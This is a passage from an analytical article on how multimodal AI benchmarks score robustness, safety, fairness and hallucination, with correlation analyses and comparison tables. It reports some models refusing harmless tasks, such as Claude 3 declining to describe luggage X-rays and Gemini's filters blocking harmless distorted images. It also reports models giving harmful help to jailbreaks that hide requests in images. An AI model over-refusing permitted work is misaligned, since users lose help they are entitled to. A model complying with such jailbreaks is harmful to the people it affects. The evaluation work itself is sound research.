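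The ranking depends on which scenarios count, which matters to anyone choosing a model for difficult pictures. If only typos count, the May version of GPT-4o is the clear winner. If all four scenarios count, it ties with the August version, and on Unicorn and Bingo alone it is behind both the August version and GPT-4o mini. Its perfect record on typos also includes a narrow win on VQAv2, where it scored 81.8% and IDEFICS 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.5%, a difference of about three questions in 1,000.

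*VHELM* doesn't state how much each scenario counts toward the overall leaderboard. Its main results table has 21 datasets. Weighting them equally, and counting a tie as half a win, gives the May version of GPT-4o an overall win rate of 79.4%, against a published 79.3%. The same method gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%, against a published 70%, so the real formula probably differs somewhat.

If the 21 datasets in the table have roughly equal weights, Unicorn gets about 4.8% of the total. Weather questions make up 13% of OODCV-VQA, the photographic part of Unicorn, so they would get about 0.6% if VHELM uses only that part. The typo tests aren't among the 21 datasets, so they may have no weight in the overall ranking, although they seem to determine GPT-4o's robustness figure.

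VizWiz, with its often blurred photographs, would also have 4.8% of the overall ranking, whichever aspect it counted towards.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. On Unicorn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% and beat eight models, while the May version of GPT-4o scored 81.5% and beat twelve, so 19 more points added four wins. The top score of 88.6% is only seven points higher but added another eight wins, because so many models scored in that range. Four models are within two points of GPT-4o, so it could easily have beaten ten or fourteen models with a different sample of questions.

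The safety scores are an extreme case. Eighteen of the 22 models gave no toxic answers in VHELM's safety test. GPT-4 Turbo's toxic fraction was 0.001, so it loses to all eighteen. A model with a perfect score beats only four rivals and ties with the other seventeen. This may be why *VHELM* finds that GPT-4o's safety performance leaves "much to be desired", even though the model gave no toxic answers.

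Averages therefore give some tests too little weight, while win rates give some too much. A test on which the models hardly differ has hardly any influence on the average in MultiTrust-X. In VHELM, which uses win rates, the same test can separate the models as sharply as any other, even if chance decides the order.

A win rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Six of the nine models that beat GPT-4o's May version on Unicorn are versions of Gemini, including three of Gemini 1.5 Pro and two of Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the comparison had included only one version of each of those two, GPT-4o would have beaten 12 of 18 rivals (67%) instead of 12 of 21 (57%) with exactly the same answers.

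The order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Across the four robustness scenarios, the May and August versions of GPT-4o are tied. Removing GPT-4o mini puts the May version ahead, by 85.0% to 83.8%. Removing IDEFICS 2 instead puts the August version ahead, by 83.8% to 82.5%. The Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, has the same well-known weakness, since a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins.

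This makes old win rates hard to reuse. Adding a 2026 model to the 2024 table would change the other models' win rates. Plain accuracy doesn't have this problem if the questions and scoring stay the same.

### When safety makes up for poor robustness

Publishing a single ranking has advantages. Someone choosing between 30 models can't easily compare ten scores for each, and will probably weigh them less consistently than a formula would. A fixed formula also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only a model's best scores. An average of many tests is usually less noisy than any one of them.

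The main objection to averaging is that high scores offset low ones. Researchers who build composite indicators, such as indices of countries' development, call this compensation. The weights determine how much of a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. With ten equal weights, a one-point gain in resistance to jailbreaking cancels a one-point loss in OOD robustness, whether or not a user would accept that trade.

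In MultiTrust-X, the version of MiniGPT-4 built on the language model Llama 2 ranks two places above mPLUG-Owl2 overall (55.69 against 52.74), despite a lower OOD score (63.00 against 74.86). Its higher scores for resisting jailbreaks (74.49 against 33.41) and for privacy leakage (69.98 against 34.59) add 7.6 points to its overall score, while its weaker OOD score subtracts only 1.2.

This order may well be right for a public chatbot, where people will try to extract harmful answers and private data. But resistance to jailbreaking doesn't help software that reads photographs of damaged parcels if the model can't make out the parcel.

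### Alternatives to a plain average

An invented example shows how much the method matters. Three models have scores out of 100 for safety, privacy and accuracy on corrupted images:

| Model | Safety | Privacy | Corrupted images | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 34 | **76.0** | 68.4 | 34 | **67%** |
| B | 86 | 78 | 58 | 74.0 | **73.0** | 58 | 50% |
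| C | 70 | 72 | 68 | 70.0 | 70.0 | **68** | 33% |

Model A wins on the average and the win rate, B on the geometric mean, and C if the lowest score decides.

The simplest alternative is to publish the separate scores as a profile and leave out the total, so that A's 34 stays visible. MultiTrust-X and VHELM both publish detailed scores next to their rankings, so readers can already compare models this way to some extent. But a profile can still hide a weak image score if one of its columns is an average, and MultiTrust's OOD column averages image and text results.

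A minimum score makes sense when failure in one area should disqualify a model. If a buyer requires at least 50 on corrupted images, A is eliminated, and B has a higher average than C. If the minimum is 60, only C qualifies. The minimum is hard to choose because GPT-4o lost 0.2% of its clean score to corruption in one suite and 38% in another. A threshold chosen for one test is therefore of little use in a different one.

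Small samples also make pass marks unreliable. If a suite requires 85% accuracy on 100 weather photographs, a model whose true accuracy is 88% would still fail about one time in seven by chance.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, in this case the cube root because there are three:

geometric mean of A = (98 × 96 × 34)^(1/3) = 68.4

A geometric mean penalises uneven results, since raising one score from 34 to 44 increases the mean far more than raising another from 86 to 96. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that high income, for example, could no longer fully offset poor health.

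However, the geometric mean penalises low scores in any category, not just robustness. In MultiTrust-X, GLM-4v-9B narrowly beats Qwen-VL-Plus on the plain average, 63.90 to 63.51. With a geometric mean, Qwen-VL-Plus would lead 62.2 to 61.5, even though GLM-4v-9B does better on OOD inputs and much better on adversarial ones (70.85 to 36.64). GLM-4v-9B would fall behind because of its lowest scores, which are for bias and privacy leakage.

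The method also has practical problems. A single zero makes the whole result zero, which would penalize Qwen-VL-Chat too heavily because its zeros in VHELM probably come partly from answering in the wrong format. It also can't handle negative numbers, so it wouldn't work with robustness drops, which are sometimes below zero.

Another option is to keep the average but try different weights and report whether the order changes. Let w be the weight of corrupted images in the invented example, with safety and privacy sharing the rest equally. The scores are then

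A = 97 − 63w

B = 82 − 24w

C = 71 − 3w

Model A ranks first when corrupted images get less than about 38% of the weight, B ranks first between 38% and 52%, and C ranks first above that. These ranges are more useful than a single ranking because readers only have to decide which range fits their purpose, without defending an exact weight. A small weight has little effect on the ranking. At 10%, the share MultiTrust-X gives to a whole sub-aspect, A would rank first even if it got every question about a corrupted image wrong.

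## Do robustness scores rise and fall with safety, fairness and hallucination scores?

Robustness scores often rise and fall with safety, fairness and hallucination scores when a comparison mixes strong and weak models, mostly because strong models do better at almost everything. Among models of similar strength, the correlation is much weaker, and leaving out two or three models can reverse its sign.

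If the models ranked in the same order on every aspect, the weights in a combined ranking would hardly matter, and a buyer could guess a model's robustness from its safety score. If the aspects are unrelated, a buyer can learn little about any one of them from a model's overall rank.

The usual measure of whether two scores rise and fall together is the correlation coefficient, r. It is +1 when both rise together in a straight line, −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The robustness scores below come from MultiTrust and VHELM, so they measure how models handle unusual images rather than blurred or foggy ones.

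### The correlations in MultiTrust

Zhang and colleagues ranked 21 models by overall trustworthiness and by general capability, measured by two broad multimodal tests, MMBench and MME. The correlation between the two was 0.60. They attribute older models' poor results on many aspects of trustworthiness to weak perception and reasoning.

A correlation of 0.60 means that capability accounts for about 36% of the variation in trustworthiness (0.60 squared). With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.82, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent. Six belong to the LLaVA family and share much of their design, and four more are versions of MiniGPT-4 or mPLUG-Owl.

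Zhang and colleagues found that, of the suite's ten sub-aspects, truthfulness, toxicity and privacy awareness are correlated, which they attribute to all three requiring a model to recognise what is in the picture. They found no significant correlation across the other aspects and conclude that a suite needs to cover all of them.

The conclusion is reasonable, but 21 models can't support it very firmly. With that many models, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between two sub-aspects were 0.4, a study this small would miss it more than half the time, so the lack of a significant correlation doesn't rule out a moderate one. Testing 45 pairs also produces about two false positives on average, even if none of the sub-aspects are related. Correcting for that would raise the threshold to about 0.66.

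Toxicity and truthfulness grades can move together because they share a marking rule. Part of the toxicity grade comes from a task in which the model has to name dangerous objects in a picture. Claude 3 recognised only 71% of them, partly because it described a drink by its colour instead of calling it alcohol. It lost points on MultiTrust's stylised images for the same kind of description.

Two tests that rely on the same skill can still be weakly correlated. Across the 21 models, accuracy at naming dangerous objects and accuracy at naming the main object in stylised images have a correlation of about 0.34. The 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.67, so the link could be due to chance. These figures, and later ones involving individual tests, are new calculations from the published scores unless credited to a paper.

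### Unusual images and social bias in VHELM

Readers can compare individual tests using VHELM's published tables. Unicorn is its test of unusual images, POPE is its test for hallucinated objects, and PAIRS is its only test of social bias.

PAIRS uses AI-generated pictures of people that are nearly identical except for the person's gender or race. The model has to answer questions about occupation, social status and possible crime, such as "Is this person a dentist or a dental hygienist?" The pictures don't contain enough information to answer, so *VHELM* adds "unclear" as an option and counts it as the right answer.

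Here is how Unicorn correlates with the other two tests in four groups of models:

| Models included | Number | Unicorn and PAIRS | Unicorn and POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 22 | +0.84 | +0.81 |
| Closed models only | 16 | +0.77 | +0.93 |
| Closed models without Claude | 12 | −0.31 | +0.69 |
| The same, without two near-duplicate Geminis | 10 | −0.28 | +0.63 |

Across all 22 models, better Unicorn scores are strongly associated with lower bias. Among the closed models, however, the correlation is weakly negative without the four Claude models and strongly positive with them. The Claude models scored between 52.5% and 62.2% on Unicorn, while the 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Writer scored between 79.6% and 88.6%. The Claude models also scored lower on PAIRS than any of those 12, from 8.0% to 61.4%. The strong correlation among closed models therefore mostly reflects the gap between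 these two groups.

The negative correlation is also weak evidence. With 12 models, the 95% interval around −0.31 runs from about −0.75 to +0.32. Most of the negative correlation comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model that appears in two versions. It had the highest Unicorn score, 88.6%, but scored only 74.0% on PAIRS, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 87% on Unicorn and between 91% and 92% on PAIRS. Among the other ten models, with both Flash versions excluded, the correlation is +0.07.

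The gap between Flash and Pro fits *VHELM*'s wider finding that models built for speed do much worse than their full-size counterparts on bias but not on the other aspects. Claude 3 Haiku, the fastest Claude 3 model, scored 8.0% on PAIRS, while Claude 3 Opus scored 58.7%. On Unicorn, Haiku did slightly better than Opus.

The link between Unicorn and POPE scores is more consistent. It stays positive in every group, though the interval among the 12 models is wide, from about 0.20 to 0.91. This makes sense because both test whether a model can tell what is in a picture. Unicorn's questions are about whether an object is there or how many there are, and POPE's are about whether particular objects are there. PAIRS tests a different skill, which is holding back from a conclusion that the picture doesn't support.

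Someone choosing among all 22 models can fairly expect one with a very low Unicorn score to do badly on PAIRS as well. But most buyers will already have ruled out the weakest models, and the correlation of +0.84 is almost no help in choosing between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How weak models can look safe

MultiTrust allows a similar comparison for safety. One of its jailbreaking tasks uses MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests made partly through pictures. Zhang and colleagues ran a short version with 168 questions. They used a classifier to check whether each answer gave the harmful help and searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to identify refusals.

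Across the 21 models, accuracy on stylised images correlates at about +0.57 with the rate of harmful answers. Taken at face value, the correlation means that models that are better at recognising these images also tend to give harmful answers more often.

These six models show why that reading is too simple:

| Model | Main object named in stylised images | Harmful answers | Refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
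| GPT-4V | 94.2% | 34.5% | 51.8% | 13.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 92.0% | 61.3% | 3.6% | 35.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.7% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude 3 | 81.8% | 8.9% | 83.3% | 7.8% |
| Otter | 79.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 95.8% |

Otter and Claude 3 have the two lowest rates of harmful answers and also the two lowest scores on stylised images. Without them, the correlation between the two measures falls from +0.57 to +0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with 19 models.

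Claude 3 refused most of the requests, while Otter almost never refused but almost never gave harmful help either. Presumably Otter didn't understand what the user wanted or couldn't do it. For example, if a picture contains the words "fake weight-loss pill" and the user asks how to market this product, a model that can't read the words may write something harmless about pills in general. It would look safe on this test, but it would have no safeguard to prevent it from giving harmful help if its reading improved.

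This happens with models other than Otter too. Averaged over all the models, about half of the answers on MM-SafetyBench were neither harmful nor refusals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to image-and-text requests too complex for the models to follow.

MultiTrust's scoring partly allows for this. For each jailbreaking test, it averages the share of answers that were not harmful with the share that were refusals:

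score = (100 − harmful answers + refusals) / 2

On MM-SafetyBench, this formula gives Claude 3 a score of 87.2 and Otter 49.1, so refusing scores higher than failing to understand. But GPT-4V gets 58.7, less than ten points above Otter, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gets only 26.5, below the 50 that a model producing only gibberish would get.

A model can also score well on fairness because it fails to answer the question properly. In one task, Zhang and colleagues showed models photographs of people and asked what type of person each represented. Only InstructBLIP and another open model, InternLM-XComposer, never gave a stereotyped answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's result to poor instruction following, and note that InternLM-XComposer produced stray special characters instead of ordinary answers. Claude 3, which did understand the question, gave stereotyped answers 2% of the time.

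### Different safety tests, different correlations

The correlation also depends on which jailbreaking test represents safety. MultiTrust uses two others in the same task. SafeBench turns a harmful request into a numbered list in a picture and asks the model to fill in the list. The simplest test, which Zhang and colleagues designed, prints a harmful activity in a picture and asks for the steps.

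| Harmful answers on | Correlation with stylised images, 21 models | Without Otter and Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | +0.57 | +0.13 |
| SafeBench | +0.34 | −0.43 |
| A harmful activity printed in a picture | +0.02 | −0.42 |

All three tests are meant to measure resistance to harmful requests in images, but their results could be used to argue that better recognition goes with more harm, goes with less harm, or is unrelated to harm. Only the +0.57 correlation is clearly different from zero on its own, and it depends on two models, one of which probably looks safe because it didn't understand the requests.

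VHELM also uses MM-SafetyBench, but it scores the answers with a classifier that detects toxic language, such as insults and threats. The classifier flagged at most 0.3% of any model's answers. Both suites tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4V, which gave no toxic answers in VHELM but gave harmful help 34.5% of the time in MultiTrust. The suites used different selections of questions, but such a large gap is more likely due to the scoring, because an answer can give harmful help, such as instructions for selling a fake medicine, without using toxic language.

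VHELM's safety scores barely vary across models, so they can't correlate meaningfully with robustness or any other score. A correlation near zero wouldn't show that safety and robustness are independent.

### General ability as a common cause

Two scores can rise together without either quality affecting the other. Taller children tend to have larger vocabularies because both height and vocabulary increase with age. General ability could similarly raise both scores here, since a more capable model may be better at recognising odd pictures and at noticing that a question has no clear answer.

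Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this idea on language models that work only with text. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a range of capability tests, here 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the like, and put them on a common scale.
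2. Find the one weighted combination of those scores along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, and it becomes each model's capability score.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher means safer.

For the 26 chat models in the study, this single capability score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. The safety tests divided sharply:

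| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | +0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question | −0.37 |
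| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A developer could raise its scores on both just by training a bigger model.

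Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. This fits much of the multimodal evidence. Naming the object in a tattoo and detecting private information in a photograph both test ability, whereas refusing a harmful request depends on what the developer trained the model to do. MultiTrust's three related sub-aspects mostly test ability.

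PAIRS doesn't fit as well, though. It closely resembles BBQ's ambiguous questions, since the right answer to both is that nobody can tell. More capable chat models did somewhat worse on those BBQ questions in Ren and colleagues' results, but in VHELM, PAIRS scores correlate positively with scores on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. The correlation is +0.84 across all 22 models and +0.63 across the 12 without Claude. PAIRS shows why Ren and colleagues warn against relying on a plausible distinction without measuring the correlation.

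### How much of the link is left after allowing for capability?

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related once a third has been taken into account. Taking MMMU as a rough measure of capability, the three correlations across VHELM's 22 models are 0.84 for Unicorn and PAIRS, 0.78 for Unicorn and MMMU, and 0.84 for PAIRS and MMMU. The partial correlation of Unicorn and PAIRS is then

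(0.84 − 0.78 × 0.84) / √((1 − 0.78²) × (1 − 0.84²)) ≈ 0.54

Capability, as measured by MMMU, seems to explain a good part of the original correlation. The remaining correlation of 0.54 could still come partly from capability, because a single exam measures it imperfectly. The interval around that figure is also wide, from about 0.14 to 0.79.

Across the 12 models without Claude, PAIRS still correlates with MMMU (+0.63), but Unicorn barely does (+0.01). Once models are good enough, their Unicorn scores seem to depend on other things, perhaps how they count or how readily they answer "yes", which may be unrelated to social bias.

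If five aspects all follow capability, a composite score that averages them mostly measures capability, and its ranking will resemble an ordinary capability ranking. MultiTrust's 0.60 suggests that this is only partly true of its overall ranking. The suite includes enough tests of refusal and privacy to make the ranking differ from one based on capability alone.

### The choice of robustness score

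Whether robustness scores rise with capability may depend on the formula used to measure robustness. Ren and colleagues found such a dependence for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Chat models' results on the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with their accuracy, but their results on another measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score includes accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better without being better calibrated.

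Robustness has a similar pair of scores, since accuracy on corrupted images includes general accuracy and the drop from clean to corrupted images subtracts it. Across the seven models in MMDT, accuracy on corrupted images correlates with accuracy on clean images at about +0.68. The drop correlates with clean accuracy at only about +0.27, meaning that more accurate models tended to lose slightly more. Seven models are far too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the weaker correlation for the drop is what one would expect.

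Accuracy under corruption should therefore correlate with scores on perception, hallucination and other tests of ability. If a suite instead reported the drop in accuracy caused by corruption, robustness might appear uncorrelated with those scores, or even negatively correlated, although the models' answers would be the same.

### Answer formats, developer policy and shared questions

Several more specific causes can link the scores too.

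Unicorn, PAIRS and POPE all penalise answers in the wrong format, so formatting errors can lower a model's robustness, fairness and hallucination scores together. Such errors probably explain part of Qwen-VL-Chat's near-zero scores on Unicorn and POPE. The model also scored zero on PAIRS, which could mean that it always chose a stereotype or that it never gave an answer the program could read. MMMU mostly requires short answers of the same kind, so controlling for it in the partial correlation above removes some of the effect of format along with that of capability.

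**Developer policy.** Companies decide what their models should refuse, and those decisions can raise some scores and lower others. Claude 3 refused nearly all the jailbreaks, but it also refused to describe X-rays of luggage, apparently because they might show dangerous objects. Scores also depend on settings. Zhang and colleagues switched off all of Gemini Pro's safety filters, and it then had the highest rate of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench. With the filters on, its safety score could have been different, but it would presumably have recognised sketches equally well.

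MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 are both available with Llama 2, a language model that its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama 2 is left unchanged in MiniGPT-4 but is trained further on images and text in mPLUG-Owl2.

| | MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object named in stylised images | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Dangerous objects recognised | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks printed in images refused | 79.5% | 14.5% |

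Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra training improved perception but badly damaged the safeguards. The two models also have different visual encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. But it shows how one decision by a developer could raise robustness while lowering safety.

Across VHELM's 22 models, robustness scores on A-OKVQA with typos correlate above 0.99 with fairness scores on the same dataset in African American English. This is almost inevitable because both tests use the same kind of question and picture, with only light changes to the wording, so it isn't evidence that robust models treat people more fairly.

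Correlations alone can't separate all these causes, so changing one model and retesting it gives better evidence. In the MultiTrust-X experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, safety training with VLGuard barely changed the OOD score, while the FARECLIP encoder lowered it along with both truthfulness scores. For this model at least, robustness to unusual images and truthfulness seem to depend partly on the same visual detail, whereas a developer can change refusals almost independently.

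Nearly all these models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models follow instructions far better, so fewer of them should look safe only because they didn't understand the prompt, or lose points for answering in the wrong format. That might weaken some correlations between aspects and strengthen others by removing noise.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability. Multimodal suites could publish this correlation for each aspect, then recalculate it leaving out each developer's models in turn. In VHELM, the same recalculation would have shown how much the link between Unicorn and PAIRS scores among closed models depends on Claude.

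## Does a corrupted image make a model less safe, less fair or less truthful?

Corrupted images seem to make models somewhat less truthful, and in one experiment noise made them write more toxic text. There is very little evidence about fairness.

Researchers can study this question by giving a model the same safety, fairness or hallucination test twice, first with clean images and then with corrupted ones. The model's training and general ability are the same both times, so any change in the score comes from the corruption or from chance. Whether robust models also tend to be safe is a separate question, which involves comparing different models.

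### What separate tests miss

Most suites can't show whether corrupted images make a model less safe, fair or truthful, because they test each aspect on its own images. MMDT and REVAL both test hallucination on clear images. They use corrupted images for a separate set of ordinary questions and count how many the model gets wrong, so their results don't show how often it invents things in corrupted images.

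Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with clean pictures and 60 with blurred ones. On the 20 questions it gets right only with clean pictures, the first model outputs a warning that the picture is too blurred, while the second confidently describes things that aren't there. Both have a robustness drop of 20 points, and they could have the same hallucination score on clean pictures. But the second model is far more dangerous for a blind person asking about a medicine label. A tester has to repeat the hallucination test with blurred pictures to tell the two apart.

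### Black bananas and language habits

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They added Gaussian noise to pictures in small steps that would eventually leave only noise. One picture showed a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the models became less likely to answer "black" and favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas.

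Leng and colleagues conclude that a model relies more on habits of language when the picture is unclear. They also found that noise made models more likely to invent objects that are common in the training pictures or that often appear alongside something in the scene. The banana is only one example of the first effect, so it doesn't show how large that effect is.

They used this finding to build visual contrastive decoding (VCD), one of the mitigation methods that the MultiTrust team later tested. At the default setting, VCD combines the model's raw scores for each possible next word as follows:

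adjusted score = 2 × score with clean picture − score with noisy picture

Suppose "yellow" scores 2.2 with the clean picture and 2.4 with the noisy one, while "black" scores 2.0 and 0.5. The model would normally favour "yellow", but the adjusted scores are 2.0 for "yellow" and 3.5 for "black". A second rule removes any word that is less than a tenth as likely as the top word when the model sees the clean picture. Researchers still study the method. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive decoding, describes it among others.

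### Noise mostly makes a model miss objects

VCD is based on the assumption that noisy images bring out hallucinations, which the method can then subtract. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested this assumption in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* using POPE, the yes-or-no test of object hallucination. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the clean images and on the noisy copies that VCD uses, and reported its accuracy and how often it answered "yes".

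Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so those two figures are enough to work out both kinds of error:

absent objects reported as present = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 50%

present objects missed = 150% − share of "yes" answers − accuracy

| Question set | Pictures | Accuracy | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, absent objects chosen at random | Clean | 87.1% | 2.1% | 23.7% |
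| | Noisy | 76.7% | 1.5% | 45.1% |
| GQA, absent objects that would fit the scene | Clean | 80.9% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| | Noisy | 71.5% | 19.8% | 37.2% |

Noise lowered accuracy by about ten points on both sets. The whole loss came from objects the model failed to report, and it invented slightly fewer objects than it did without noise. If a suite ran POPE on noisy pictures and reported only accuracy, the model would seem to hallucinate more, when it had mostly become worse at seeing. In a yes-or-no test, a model that can't make out an object may also have no better answer than "no".

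This also undermines VCD. Since noisy pictures push the model towards "no", subtracting their scores pushes its final answers towards "yes". That raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on the COCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on the GQA questions, where it already said "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues got similar gains on COCO by just telling models to answer "yes" if possible. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote open-ended descriptions, VCD made hallucination slightly worse, which fits the small fall in truthfulness it caused in MultiTrust-X.

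Noise can also push models towards "yes". *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 pure noise instead of a picture, with prompts designed to cause hallucination. The models tended to answer "yes" and offer explanations, even when the prompt was misleading. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference between the "yes" and "no" results. A leading question suggests that there is something to see, unlike a neutral one such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

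### Free descriptions and other corruptions

Free descriptions give a model more room to invent things. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) tracked the objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented as noise increased. After 100 steps of noise, the vast majority were objects the model hadn't invented for the clean image. The number of invented objects could therefore stay the same while almost every one of them changed. This result also complicates the explanation that hallucinations come from language habits, because those that came purely from habit should have remained after noise was added.

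The broadest comparison across types of corruption is from Ding, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Hallu-PI*. They tested nine models, including GPT-4V and Gemini, with clean pictures and with noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruptions such as pixelation and JPEG compression. One measure is the share of objects in a description that aren't on the annotators' list for that picture. The other uses pairs of questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and a model has to get both right. These are the averages over the nine models, calculated from the published scores:

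| Measure | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named objects not on the list (lower is better) | 67.3% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| Question pairs answered correctly | 31.9% | 29.7% | 30.3% | 30.2% | 27.0% |

Every type of corruption made both averages worse, though mostly by only a point or two. Digital corruptions did the most harm, and weather corruptions did little. The first measure is surprisingly high even for clean pictures, probably because the annotators listed only some of what each picture shows, so a model can be penalized for naming something that is actually there. This should affect clean and corrupted pictures alike, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

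Both measures are useful because a model can get worse on one without getting worse on the other. With digital corruption, GPT-4V's share of correct question pairs fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, but the share of unlisted objects in its descriptions also fell slightly, from 66.1% to 65.4%. Newer models may behave differently.

Charts may be a harder case, because a plausible wrong number is difficult to notice. *Losing the Plot* (2025) includes a corrupted chart that people find hard to read but that a model still tries to answer questions about. Errors on charts include made-up values and trends read in the wrong direction, and a user who can't read the chart can't easily catch either.

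### More toxic replies under noise

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, made the same comparison for safety. They gave three open models an image with each of 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, then repeated the test with mild random noise added to the images. A classifier counted the toxic replies.

They also retrained each model separately on two datasets. VLGuard contains safety examples with clean pictures. Robust-VLGuard adds noise to many of its pictures and includes harmful requests unrelated to the picture.

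| Model | Safety training | Toxic replies, clean | Toxic replies, noisy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None added | 50.5% | 57.2% | +6.7 |
| | VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | +12.2 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | +4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 57.7% | 60.1% | +2.4 |
| | VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | +2.0 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | −1.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None added | 34.8% | 44.1% | +9.3 |
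| | VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | +2.4 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | +0.5 |

All three original models became more toxic. With 1,200 prompts, LLaVA's rise of 2.4 points could be chance, but the rises for InternVL2 and MiniGPT-4 are less likely to be.

The most important row is InternVL2 with VLGuard. Noise raised its share of toxic replies by more than 12 points but lowered its score on MM-Vet, a test of general helpfulness, by only 0.3 points, from 42.9 to 42.6. Neither an ordinary robustness test nor a safety test with clean images would have revealed the increase in toxic replies.

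Training with noise seems to help, but the two sets of training examples also differ in other ways, so noise may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment used one type of corruption at one strength. It measured toxic language, mostly in response to provocative text, so it provides little evidence about whether a blurred picture makes a model more likely to help with a crime.

Corruption can also cause safety filters to block harmless images. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus with three types of corruption at five levels of severity. Gemini's safety settings blocked distorted images in eight cases, although none of the originals was explicit. Such blocks were rare among the study's more than 3,700 answers, but someone who relies on a model to describe their surroundings would still find them confusing.

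### Text questions with a noise image attached

MultiTrust uses images of pure noise for a different purpose. They are one of three kinds of irrelevant image (noise, plain colours and ordinary photographs) that it pairs with its text tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected ten images of each kind and used three of each for every question.

Ordinary photographs reduced some models' accuracy more than noise or plain colours did. When judging whether a piece of unusual text was positive or negative, InternLM-XComposer lost 27.9% of its accuracy with photographs and ShareGPT4V lost 20.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a natural image draws the model's attention away from the text. Noise and plain colours contain less for the model to describe.

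The effect on safety could be far larger than any effect in the noise experiment above. When asked to continue toxic text, GPT-4V refused 26.2% of the time without an image and 98.6% with an irrelevant one. CogVLM's refusal rate fell from 66.2% to 13.6%. These figures combine the three kinds of image, so they don't show the effect of noise alone.

None of this measures corruption, because a noise image has no clean version to compare it with. But it does show why a safety experiment needs a clean picture as its baseline. A tester who compared a noisy photograph with no photograph could easily blame the noise for an effect that any picture would have had.

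### Fairness

None of these experiments tests whether corruption widens the gaps between groups of people or between regions. The closest result in MultiTrust is that models show ideological and cultural biases even when the image is irrelevant, but this again concerns the presence of an image, not its quality. HumaniBench comes much closer to such a test by measuring robustness gaps between social groups.

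A proper test of fairness would use the same photographs with and without corruption and report results for each group separately. Suppose a model describes people from one region correctly 92% of the time and people from another 90%, and blur lowers these figures to 86% and 74%. The average drop is 11 points, but the gap between the regions grows from 2 points to 12.

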